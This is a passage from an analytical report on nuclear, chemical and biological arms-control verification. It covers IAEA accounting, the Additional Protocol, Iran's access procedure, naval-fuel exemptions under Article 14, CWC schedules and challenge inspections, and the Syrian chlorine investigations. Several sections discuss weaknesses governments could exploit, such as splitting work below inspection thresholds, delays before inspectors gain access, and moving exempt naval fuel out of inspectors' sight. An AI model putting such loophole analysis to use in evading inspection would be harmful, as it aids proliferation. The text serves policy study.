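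Material at enrichment plants is easier to account for. A large plant might take in 5,000 metric tons of natural uranium a year, containing about 35,500 kilograms of uranium-235. An error of 0.2 percent is about 71 kilograms, slightly less than one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium.

### Seals and cameras

Accounts reveal a loss only when someone measures the material and compares the result with the records. Between measurements, the IAEA uses seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where inspected material is and that nobody has touched it. Once inspectors have measured a container's contents and sealed it, they can check the seal on their next visit instead of measuring everything again. Seals are easy to cut, but inspectors can tell when someone has removed one.

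Many power reactors run for about 18 months between refuelings. Inspectors seal the reactor and verify the fuel when the operator next opens it, rather than asking the operator to open it just for a count. They also use cameras to monitor places such as storage pools, where a crane moving a heavy container is hard to miss. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, even by accident, the record has a gap, and inspectors may have to measure the material again.

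The IAEA can inspect continuously at plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors follow the main operations as they happen, in person or through instruments, and compare them with the operator's reports.

### The dispute over large plants

Critics have argued for decades that these measures are not enough. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a group that opposed the civilian use of plutonium. He concluded that technical and political obstacles kept the IAEA from meeting its own detection goals at large reprocessing plants and plutonium fuel factories. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* takes up his argument. The center's *Unsafeguardable* adds enrichment plants to the facilities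 that put the most strain on inspectors.

The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that the chance of detecting a loss through material accounting is low when a plant's inventory or throughput is very large. It describes its goals as performance targets, and at the largest plants it supplements the accounting with other measures. At Rokkasho, inspectors examined the piping during construction, and the IAEA set up a laboratory on the site.

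This is a reasonable answer, but it is hard to test. Statisticians can calculate how likely the balance is to reveal a given loss, but they cannot do so for a mixture of cameras, seals and inspectors, so the IAEA cannot demonstrate that these measures make up the whole difference. An accident in Britain suggests that even a large loss can go unnoticed for some time. In 2005 the operators of the Thorp reprocessing plant found that liquid containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium had leaked onto the floor of a sealed cell over a period of months. The accounts helped reveal the shortfall, but much too late to meet a one-month detection goal.

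In practice, the problem affects few countries, because most large reprocessing plants are in states that already have nuclear weapons, with Japan the exception. But the figures strengthen the case against letting other countries build such plants on the assumption that inspectors can keep track of the plutonium.

### The yearly conclusion

Each year the IAEA reviews its evidence and draws a conclusion for each state. The wording of the conclusion depends on what the agency had the right to inspect.

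- For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, it can normally conclude that the declared material remained in peaceful activities.
- For a state that also accepts the Additional Protocol, a set of stronger inspection rules, it can eventually reach the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities.
- India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only on particular items. The conclusion covers those items, as the Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes. For the five recognized nuclear powers, it covers selected facilities.

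The IAEA takes a long time to reach the broader conclusion. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that 75 states had it for 2025, while the IAEA was still evaluating 63 others with both agreements. The IAEA draws this conclusion when it has found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activity, which does not prove that there is none.

When the IAEA draws no conclusion about a state, it is not accusing that state of wrongdoing. It could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some of the material, but it found nothing in Ukraine to cause concern. The IAEA (2025) has also stopped drawing any conclusion for states with very little nuclear material that still have an old form of agreement suspending most inspections.

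An accurate count can also leave open the main question of why the material was made. In June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified the amount and location of all but 8 kilograms, but that did not explain why Iran had made it with no obvious civilian need for it.

### Why the count missed Iraq

During the 1980s, inspectors checked Iraq's declared fuel for the research reactors at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was spending heavily on a secret program to enrich uranium, mostly by separating the isotopes with large electromagnets, and later also with centrifuges. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not visit. They uncovered the program only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers.

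Better measurements would not have revealed undeclared uranium, because the material balance compares a state's declared records with its declared stock and comes out the same whether or not the state has other uranium elsewhere. Specialists distinguish between correctness, whether the declaration is accurate, and completeness, whether anything is missing from it. Before 1991 the IAEA tested mainly for correctness, and Bytchkov and Carlson's (2024) history of the safeguards system treats those years as a separate stage.

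Legal limits were only part of the problem. Iraq's agreement covered all nuclear material in peaceful activities, whether or not Iraq had declared it, and the IAEA could ask for a "special inspection" of places outside the routine. But the governments that negotiated the standard agreement around 1970 had limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants, partly to protect industrial secrets. The IAEA had never used a special inspection to look for a hidden plant, and it received little intelligence about where to look.

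Iraq also shows why timeliness matters for declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash program to use its safeguarded reactor fuel in a bomb. The war stopped the work while it was still at an early stage, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel.

A year after the Gulf War, inspections in North Korea showed that laboratory analysis could help detect a false declaration. North Korea said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the IAEA's analysis of samples from the site indicated that it had separated plutonium several times over several years. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, and the inspectors had no way to force access.

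### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began a review called Programme 93+2 to find ways of checking that states' declarations were complete. The agency could introduce some measures under its existing agreements, including environmental sampling in places that inspectors already had the right to enter. Other measures needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to provide it. States that accept the protocol take on three main obligations.

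A country that has brought the Additional Protocol into force must declare much more than its uranium and plutonium. The declaration covers mines, every building on a nuclear site, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, exports of specialized equipment, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. These details are useful because they must be consistent with each other. A country that makes centrifuge parts but declares no enrichment plant will have to explain what the parts are for.

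The state must also let inspectors in at short notice, generally 24 hours. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples at places the state has not declared. But the IAEA normally has to specify a question or inconsistency it wants to resolve, and the state can cover equipment or restrict inspectors' routes to protect secrets.

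Environmental sampling, the third element, is the most powerful. The inspector and an assistant first wipe their own hands and clothes so that the laboratory can rule out particles they brought with them. The inspector then wipes a surface with a very clean piece of cotton while the assistant handles everything else, to avoid contamination. The laboratory examines individual particles a few thousandths of a millimeter across. If an operator claims to enrich uranium to 5 percent and a particle turns out to be 20 percent uranium-235, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

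Uranium particles last a long time. The IAEA (2025) concluded, partly from such particles, that three undeclared locations in Iran had been part of a structured nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s. Inspectors took the samples more than 15 years after the program ended, and by the IAEA's account Iran had tried to clean up the sites.

Swiping also eases the conflict between transparency and secrecy. At centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5 percent or less, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, look around, take readings and swipe surfaces. They can find out whether the plant has enriched uranium beyond the declared level without learning how the centrifuges work.

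The protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary. The European Union calls it part of the current standard for verification under the NPT, but Brazil, which enriches uranium, has long declined to adopt it. Some critics also worry that once a state has the broader conclusion, the IAEA can reduce routine inspections at some of that state's declared plants. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center warned against pursuing this approach at the expense of better accounting. The concern is reasonable for plants that handle plutonium in bulk, but less convincing for an ordinary power reactor, where a missing fuel assembly is easy to notice.

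The IAEA now plans its inspections for each state as a whole. Its analysts work out the ways a country could obtain material for a bomb and concentrate on the most important steps. Russia and some other governments objected that this could let political considerations influence inspections. The IAEA replied that the method gives it no new rights and uses only objective factors, such as the kinds of nuclear facilities a country has and its record of cooperation. The analysts deliberately do not judge whether the country intends to build a bomb.

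### The extra rules for Iran

Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006, and again from January 2016 under the nuclear deal. The deal, which the UN Security Council attached to its resolution, went further than the protocol in several ways:

| What the IAEA could do | Duration | What it guarded against |
|---|---|---|
| Follow all uranium ore concentrate to the conversion plant | 25 years | A secret supply of uranium |
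| Count and number centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, and watch the machines that make them | 20 years | A secret stock of centrifuges |
| Monitor stored centrifuges continuously | 15 years | Their unannounced return to use |
| Enter Natanz and Fordow, daily if it asked | 15 years | Forbidden work at known plants |
| Use electronic seals and instruments that measure enrichment continuously | 15 years or longer | Gaps between visits |

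Iran also agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors and give them long-term visas.

These measures covered the supply chain from the mine to the centrifuge, so a secret enrichment plant would have needed secret sources of both uranium and centrifuges. The deal also banned any enrichment outside Natanz for 15 years, whatever its purpose, just as the American plan of 1946 would have banned any mine outside international control.

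Iran and its critics argued most about suspected sites that Iran had not declared. The Additional Protocol sets no firm deadline for settling a dispute over access, so the deal added one:

1. The IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned and asks for an explanation.
2. If the explanation does not satisfy it, it requests access in writing. Iran may suggest another way to settle the matter, and the two sides have 14 days from the request to agree.
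3. If they fail, the Joint Commission has 7 days to decide what Iran should do. Five of its eight members are enough.
4. Iran has 3 more days to comply.

The members were the deal's seven governments and the European Union, so the five Western members could outvote China, Iran and Russia if all five agreed. The main text of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) set the procedure to last 15 years.

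Opponents of the deal complained that 24 days was far from the "anytime, anywhere" access that some of them had demanded, and that the first step had no time limit. Supporters replied that 24 days was too short to remove every trace of uranium. Their view is supported by a case from 2003, when inspectors found particles of enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran even though Iran had kept them from taking samples for several months and had renovated the building. But this argument applies only to activities that involve nuclear material. Tests of explosives or electronics might leave no traces for swipe samples to pick up, and for those a delay of more than three weeks is a weakness.

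The deadline was still better than none. When the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared places in January 2020, it relied on the Additional Protocol instead of the deal's procedure, and Iran did not let inspectors in until late August. Iran stopped applying both the protocol and the deal's extra measures in February 2021, and the IAEA has since lost continuity of knowledge of much of the material it had counted.

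## Exempting material for a permitted military use

A state can also legally move nuclear material out of inspectors' sight. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not submarine reactors, so a state without nuclear weapons may take uranium out of ordinary safeguards to fuel a warship. No such state has done so yet. The six countries that run nuclear-powered submarines (Britain, China, France, India, Russia and the United States) all have nuclear weapons. Australia, Brazil and South Korea plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines that carry only conventional arms. A reactor needs no air, so it can keep a submarine underwater for months, while a diesel-electric submarine has to come up regularly to recharge its batteries.

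The NPT's drafters deliberately left this gap by requiring safeguards, in Article III, only on material in "peaceful" nuclear activities. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, attributes the limit mainly to interventions by Italy and West Germany in the treaty talks of 1967 and 1968. His *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025) calls the result a loophole. *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Mayhew 2023) agrees that the treaty permits naval fuel at any enrichment level, whether the state makes or imports it.

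### What Article 14 requires

The procedure is in paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, which usually becomes Article 14 of the agreement a state signs. It has four steps:

1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It must make clear that using the material this way breaks no promise to keep it for peaceful purposes, and that the material will not go into nuclear explosives while it is exempt.
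2. The state and the IAEA make an arrangement that identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. Ordinary safeguards on the material stop, but only while it is in the military activity. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of its exempt material, and of any exports.
4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material goes back into a peaceful activity.

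The IAEA must give its agreement "as promptly as possible", and the agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting. The IAEA has no say over whether the state should have a submarine, and no right to classified information about it.

Article 14 sets no maximum quantity or period. The model agreement's general exemption, by contrast, is limited to one kilogram of enriched uranium and plutonium, adjusted for enrichment, which is equivalent to 5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. A submarine core needs far more.

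The choice of supplier matters because exporters usually sell uranium on condition that the buyer uses it peacefully. American Section 123 agreements rule out military use, so South Korea could not simply move American-supplied fuel into a submarine. Australia, Britain and the United States signed a separate agreement on naval propulsion in 2024.

The third and fourth steps leave open when a military activity begins and ends. If it begins when the uranium enters a naval fuel factory, a large stock could sit outside safeguards as powder or metal, the forms easiest to divert. If it begins when the crew closes the reactor, all the exempt uranium is inside a submarine. A navy could also keep used fuel in its own store for years and say that it had not yet returned to peaceful use. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) report on Australia lists the starting conditions, the duration and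 the point at which safeguards resume as still under negotiation.

### Australia, Brazil and South Korea

| | Australia | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Weapon-grade uranium | Low-enriched uranium | Low-enriched uranium, up to 20 percent |
| Supplier | Britain and the United States, inside finished reactors | Brazil itself | Imported uranium made into fuel at home; supplier undecided |
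| First submarine | Early 2030s | Launch planned for 2037 | Launch planned for the mid-2030s |
| Additional Protocol | Yes | No | Yes |
| Talks with the IAEA | Under way since the 2021 announcement | Under way since May 2022 | First technical consultation on October 8, 2026 |

None of the three had concluded an arrangement by late November 2026.

The Australian program is the most worrying in terms of its fuel. The size of a naval core is secret, but outside estimates put the core of an American Virginia-class submarine at around half a ton of weapon-grade uranium. Each such core would contain 18 or 19 significant quantities, and Australia plans a fleet of eight submarines. By comparison, the enrichment calculation for Iran implies that a ton of uranium enriched to 20 percent would yield about eight significant quantities, and only after further enrichment.

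The Australian program looks the safest when judged by who handles the fuel. Australia has told the IAEA's Board of Governors that it will not enrich uranium, reprocess used fuel or make reactor fuel. It will receive the reactors as complete, welded power units. To get at the uranium, Australia would have to cut a unit open and dissolve the fuel in a chemical plant that it does not have. An American core lasts as long as the submarine, about 33 years, so nobody needs to open it for refueling.

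Brazil will do all the work at home. Its navy developed the country's centrifuges, and Brazil (2022), in a working paper for other NPT members, said that all the navy's nuclear facilities are under safeguards and will remain so. Article 13 of the safeguards agreement it shares with Argentina provides for "special procedures" while the fuel is in use, whereas the model agreement says that safeguards will not apply. Brazil interprets this as allowing real checks. It says that used fuel will go into a cooling pool and return to standard safeguards when it moves to dry storage. Under that wording, the special procedures could continue for years after the fuel leaves the submarine. Army Recognition's *Brazil wants 3 nuclear submarines to cut response time* (2026) reports that the builders plan to lay the keel in 2027.

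South Korea is in between. It told the IAEA in June 2026 that it would seek an Article 14 arrangement and gave formal notice on September 2, according to the Korean service of VOA, a US government broadcaster. Its plan calls for long operating cycles "in order to minimize nuclear fuel replacement", as quoted in *South Korea to build nuclear-powered submarines* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026). Long cycles are harder to achieve with low-enriched fuel. They also mean fewer refuelings, when inspectors can count the fuel but a government can also remove some.

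The larger worry about South Korea is that it hopes to begin enriching uranium at home. The Arms Control Association's *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (2026) points out that a country enriching its own submarine fuel could use the same technology to make weapon-grade uranium. South Korea plans to import the uranium for its submarines, which would avoid this risk if it finds a seller.

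### Checking the fuel without seeing the reactor

Inspecting a submarine's reactor core would reveal military secrets, such as the boat's top speed and how long it can run, so the trade-off between transparency and security is especially severe. Inspectors could still track the fuel by measuring it before it enters the submarine and after it leaves, and by making sure that nobody opens the reactor in between.

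At a fuel factory, inspectors can measure the uranium going in and the scrap coming out. The rest must be in the fuel or still in the plant, and they can calculate this amount without seeing the shape of any fuel element. To check a closed container of finished fuel, they could use a radiation detector with an information barrier, a set of electronics that turns a detailed reading into a green or red light. Green would mean that the container holds at least the declared amount of uranium-235. The navy would worry that the device kept a secret record, and the inspectors would worry that someone had rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several identical devices, pick one at random to use, and let both sides take another apart.

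Inspectors could then follow the container to the shipyard and seal the reactor compartment once the fuel is inside. With a welded unit from abroad, they would not have seen the fuel go in, so they would depend on the suppliers' declaration, perhaps with a measurement taken through the closed unit.

Nobody would inspect the submarine at sea, but removing fuel there is not practical. Removal requires a dock, a crane, heavy shielding and usually cutting a hole in the hull, and satellites can see a submarine that stays in dock for months. When the submarine returns, inspectors could check the seals without entering the reactor compartment. Crossing an ocean under reactor power shows that the reactor contains fuel, but not that all of the fuel is there.

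Measurement is much less precise at the end of the core's life, because the reactor has burned some of the uranium. Each megawatt-day of heat uses up about 1.2 grams of uranium-235, so a reactor that averaged 20 megawatts for ten years would consume about 90 kilograms. If the navy kept its power records secret and inspectors could estimate the average only to within 30 percent, their estimate of the uranium consumed could be off by about 27 kilograms. That is more than a significant quantity for highly enriched fuel and about a third of one for low-enriched fuel. Inspectors could make a better estimate by measuring the radioactive products in the used fuel, but this would also reveal how hard the submarine has worked. They therefore have to rely heavily on unbroken seals, especially for Australia.

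The IAEA has begun developing practical inspection methods in Brazil, which is building a prototype of its submarine reactor on land. *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), the IAEA's report on Brazil, says that inspectors and Brazilian officials devised a way to check the building against its design while protecting sensitive information, and tried it there in September 2024. The experience is useful, but a building under construction is easier to inspect than a submarine in service.

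Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, wants inspectors to be able to check that the material is "only being used as the engine for a submarine", as The Korea Times quoted him in April 2026. Article 14 entitles them to know the quantity and composition of the exempt material, but does not clearly let them check how it is used. Most of the other information or access they would need depends on what the state will accept. Australia has said it may offer extra access. At the October consultation, the IAEA suggested that South Korea consider "possible transparency measures", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’* (2026).

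### The dispute at the IAEA's Board

China objects to leaving these arrangements to the IAEA's staff and the state concerned. It has repeatedly put AUKUS, the 2021 pact under which Britain and the United States are helping Australia get its submarines, on the agenda of the 35-member Board. On November 18, 2026, its ambassador, Li Song, extended the objection to South Korea, calling that country's program the second case, after AUKUS, of a transfer of nuclear material for non-peaceful purposes. He said the Board and all member states should first discuss and agree on the safeguards.

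According to VOA's paraphrase of a State Department statement, the United States replied that the IAEA has "established authority" to negotiate Article 14 arrangements. Britain had already answered for the AUKUS partners in a September speech, published as the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2026). Its delegate said that states have a right to negotiate with the IAEA in confidence, that the NPT allows transfers of naval fuel at any enrichment level, and that China was interfering for political reasons. She called it "categorically false" that anyone would bypass the Board, since the finished arrangement will go to the Board "for appropriate action".

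The United States and its AUKUS partners have the better legal case. Mayhew's account of the talks that produced the model agreement shows that the IAEA's head at the time proposed making Board approval compulsory and that governments rejected the idea. They did not want any state to be able to block an arrangement because it disliked the military use. Requiring every member to agree would let China block an arrangement for submarines meant partly to counter its own navy. But "appropriate action" is vague. It could mean that the Board votes to approve the arrangement or merely notes that it has received it, and the AUKUS partners have not said which they expect.

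China also has a reasonable point about precedent, whatever its motives. Nearly every non-nuclear member of the NPT has a similar clause in its safeguards agreement, so the first arrangement will affect what later applicants expect. The concern extends beyond China. Indonesia organized a meeting on naval nuclear propulsion during the July 2024 NPT talks because members disagreed about it (Delaflora Cassol and Revill, 2025, *Strengthening NPT Safeguards Regime Naval Nuclear Propulsion Development*). Iran and Canada are among the other countries that have shown an interest in nuclear-powered submarines (Da Silva, *Safeguards and nuclear-powered submarines*).

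A submarine program could have given Iran a lawful military use for its uranium enriched to 60 percent. A government that wanted a bomb could openly enrich uranium, supposedly for its navy, claim the exemption, and keep the material close to weapon grade in a place inspectors could not enter. It would still have to declare the quantity, and a fake program would be hard to sustain without a reactor, a shipyard and trained crews. But under Article 14 the IAEA cannot refuse the exemption because the program looks implausible.

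The AUKUS partners say that Australia's arrangement will set the "highest non-proliferation standard". *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2025) records that they also reject a single model for every country. Some variation is sensible, since sealing a welded reactor cannot replace inspecting a fuel factory. But without a single model, a strict Australian arrangement would not oblige the next country to accept equally strict terms. Brazil already maintains that it can use its exemption without adopting the Additional Protocol.

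Suppliers can demand more than Article 14 requires. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not provide nuclear material if the talks with the IAEA went badly, which gives South Korea a strong reason to accept close inspection. No supplier has this leverage over Brazil or any other country that can enrich its own fuel.

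## Verifying chemicals and pathogens, where amounts prove little

Naval uranium is scarce, and inspectors can weigh it before it goes into a submarine, whereas toxic chemicals move through thousands of ordinary factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans these chemicals according to their purpose, under its general purpose criterion, but inspectors could never visit every factory to check what each chemical is for. Negotiators therefore added schedules, which are lists of chemicals with thresholds above which a company must report them and admit inspectors. The purpose-based ban also covers toxic chemicals that are not on the schedules.

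### The schedules

The three schedules rank chemicals roughly by their importance in chemical warfare and by how much industry uses them, according to UK government guidance on inspections (2016). The thresholds below come from the treaty text, as reproduced in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, and from guidance by the UK government (2025) and India's national authority, NACWC.

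| Group | Examples | A site must declare above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | BZ, an incapacitating drug | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Rest of Schedule 2A | Two other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 metric ton |
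| Schedule 2B | Ingredients of some inks and flame retardants | 1 ton | 10 tons |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tons | 200 tons |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tons | 200 tons |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | Many solvents and plastics ingredients | 200 tons | 200 tons |

The system covers unlisted chemicals because the plants that make them can often switch to other products. The reporting threshold is lower for those that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because many known chemical weapons contain these elements.

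A government may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. Armies use small amounts to test gas masks, and nitrogen mustard, a relative of mustard gas, was one of the first cancer drugs. A country may hold no more than one metric ton in total at any time and acquire no more than one ton in a year. According to FAS's copy of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, most production must take place at a single small plant. Its reaction vessels may hold at most 100 liters each and 500 liters in total, so inspectors can check its capacity from the equipment rather than its records.

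The one-ton cap makes sense as a limit on armies. Russia declared about 40,000 tons of chemical weapons under the treaty and the United States declared about 28,000, so a ton would make little difference on a battlefield. But a ton could still kill many people in a city. In 1995 a Japanese cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few kilograms of impure sarin.

Strict rules for small amounts can also hinder legitimate work. Laboratories use traces of saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison found in some shellfish, in diagnostic tests. The treaty originally required 30 days' notice before any shipment to another country. Since 1999 governments have been able to send up to 5 milligrams for medical or diagnostic purposes and report it the same day.

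A Schedule 2 inspection resembles an audit. Suppose a factory uses 12 tons of a Schedule 2B chemical each year to make flame retardant. It gets at least 48 hours' notice, and the visit lasts up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors compare the records with the declaration, follow the pipes from the delivery area to the product store, and take samples to look for undeclared listed chemicals. If the 12 tons went into flame retardant, the factory should have made and sold a matching amount. The inspectors also check that the site is not making a Schedule 1 agent.

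A government could avoid these visits by spreading the work among sites that each stay below the threshold. Sites above the threshold are also inspected infrequently. Before the pandemic, the treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, inspected about 240 of roughly 5,000 eligible industrial sites a year, or each site about once in twenty years on average, though it visits riskier sites more often. No routine factory inspection is known to have exposed a weapons program. That may be because inspections deter companies from helping with one, or because governments that cheat do the work elsewhere.

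### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine is on none of the schedules. It is also not an organic chemical, so the rules for unlisted chemicals don't apply to it, and a company can make any amount without telling the OPCW.

Adding chlorine to a schedule of controlled chemicals would achieve little. Suppose a country uses 100,000 tons a year and its inspectors can account for it to within 1 percent. The 1,000 tons they could miss would fill 10,000 cylinders of 100 kilograms each. A threshold low enough to catch a few cylinders would also cover waterworks, paper mills and swimming pool suppliers, and inspectors could learn nothing about an army's plans from those users' honest declarations.

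Syria joined the CWC in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tons of chemical weapons and ingredients. Other countries shipped most of this abroad for destruction. In 2014, reports emerged that helicopters were dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns. The CWC had let Syria keep its chlorine, which the country also needed to treat drinking water.

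It took several investigations with different powers to establish what had happened. An OPCW fact-finding mission, set up in 2014, could report whether someone had used a chemical weapon but not who had used it. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW then blamed Syrian forces for three chlorine attacks and a sarin attack, and the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard gas. Russia vetoed the team's renewal in 2017. The following year, the OPCW's members voted to let the organization itself name those responsible, and it created the Investigation and Identification Team to do this.

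That team attributed three attacks in Latamneh in March 2017 and one in Saraqeb in February 2018 to Syrian forces, according to The Irish Times' *Syrian air force blamed for deadly chlorine attack in Douma* (2023). Al-Monitor (2021) reported that the Saraqeb attack killed nobody and gave 12 people symptoms. Investigators can therefore sometimes reconstruct even a small attack.

The deadliest chlorine attack the investigators examined took place in Douma on the evening of April 7, 2018, during a government offensive. The OPCW (2023) concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter dropped two yellow cylinders on apartment buildings, killing 43 people whom the team could name. One cylinder burst and filled its building with gas, while the other landed in an apartment and leaked slowly.

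### How investigators prove a gas attack

The use of chlorine as a weapon is harder to prove than the use of sarin. Sarin breaks down into substances that have hardly any other source, and doctors can find signs of it in victims' blood for weeks. Chlorine gas drifts away or reacts with whatever it touches, mostly leaving chlorides, which are also in table salt. Investigators therefore look for less common compounds that form when concentrated chlorine reacts with materials such as wood. Bleach can produce some of these too, so a sample alone rarely proves that chlorine gas was used.

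In Douma, the first OPCW mission took more than 100 samples from about seven sites, according to The New Arab's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma in 2018*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine as a weapon, but it had no authority to assign blame. Al-Monitor (2023) reported that the later team examined 70 environmental and medical samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images, computer models of how the gas spread, and simulations of how the cylinders fell.

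The samples and the victims' symptoms point to chlorine, while the damage to the cylinders and roofs indicates that the cylinders fell from a height. Only the government and its allies were flying helicopters over Douma, so evidence of an airdrop also suggests who carried out the attack. Identifying the attacker would have been much harder if both sides had had aircraft or if someone had released the gas on the ground.

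Syria and Russia said the rebels had staged the scene. A former OPCW inspector argued that someone had more probably placed the cylinders by hand, and a colleague complained that the OPCW had suppressed doubts about the chemistry. The later team examined the staging theory and found no concrete evidence for it. The theory also needs a separate explanation for the 43 deaths, so the OPCW's account is considerably stronger. But the team used the usual standard of proof for international inquiries, "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court would require.

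Syria had meanwhile hidden part of its older arsenal from inspectors. Its first declaration looked incomplete almost from the start, and OPCW staff spent a decade asking about the gaps. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government opened sites to the inspectors. In May 2026 they found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that OPCW members restored the voting rights they had suspended in 2021. As in Iraq before 1991, inspectors could not establish what a government had left out by checking what it had declared.

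### The inspection nobody has requested

The CWC contains a remedy for incomplete declarations that looks powerful on paper. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused government may not refuse. Gade (2013), a former OPCW chief inspector, calls it the most significant part of the treaty. It works as follows:

1. The accuser names the site and gives the information behind its suspicion. Under Article IX, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces it, governments must refrain from unfounded requests.
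2. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. That takes a three-quarters majority.
3. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.
4. The two sides negotiate the exact boundary of the area, while inspectors monitor vehicles leaving it. They must get inside within 108 hours of entering the country.
5. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours. The host may cover secret equipment or limit the inspectors to a sample of rooms, but must then try to answer their concern in some other way.

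A government could therefore have about five days between the first warning and when inspectors enter the site. That is probably too little time to remove every trace of a nerve agent plant, but plenty to return a few chlorine cylinders to a waterworks.

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. The United States has publicly accused several members, including Iran and Russia, of breaking the treaty, but has never asked for one. The risks to the accuser help explain why. It may have to reveal what its spies know, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim to be innocent. The accused may also retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's own military sites. Governments can raise a suspicion privately with much less risk. After so many years without a request, the first would also look like a grave escalation,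 which makes each government more reluctant to make it.

A challenge inspection would have added little in Syria once the OPCW had special missions there, and the government's control over access would still have been a problem. Sudan is a better test of challenge inspections. Witnesses and rights groups have accused its army of using chlorine in 2024 and 2025 during its war with a paramilitary force, which Sudan denies. A team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses and found credible evidence that people had been exposed to toxic chemicals, but not enough to identify the chemical or conclude that it was a weapon. In one case, two witnesses described an aircraft over an oil refinery north of Khartoum, falling objects that looked like barrels, and about 20 workers who had trouble breathing. Two of the former officials called for an OPCW investigation, according to allAfrica's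 *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

The OPCW's staff cannot open an investigation themselves. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the organization's head told members that only they could take decisive action on credible allegations. Members have so far chosen a milder step, requesting clarification under Article IX. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) reports that on November 24, 2026, the current director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said she was disappointed that Sudan had still not sent enough detail. She asked governments holding evidence to share it, in confidence if necessary.

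### Why counting germs does not work

Accounting for uranium works because the amount stays nearly the same unless someone adds or removes some, but microbes multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour can have a billion descendants in 15 hours, given enough nutrients. A laboratory could therefore hide one vial, destroy the rest of its stock in front of inspectors, and regrow it later. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no counterpart to the CWC's one-ton limit.

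An inspector can also check whether a laboratory's size, equipment and secrecy fit its declared work. But a vaccine factory and a weapons plant both grow dangerous microbes, and a defensive laboratory may have good reasons for high security.

The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and then secretly built the largest germ weapons program in history. From the early 1970s, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. The whole program employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected that the program existed but badly underestimated its scale.

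The one major clue was an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. In the early 1990s a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been on a single day in April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound, which meant the spores had escaped from it.

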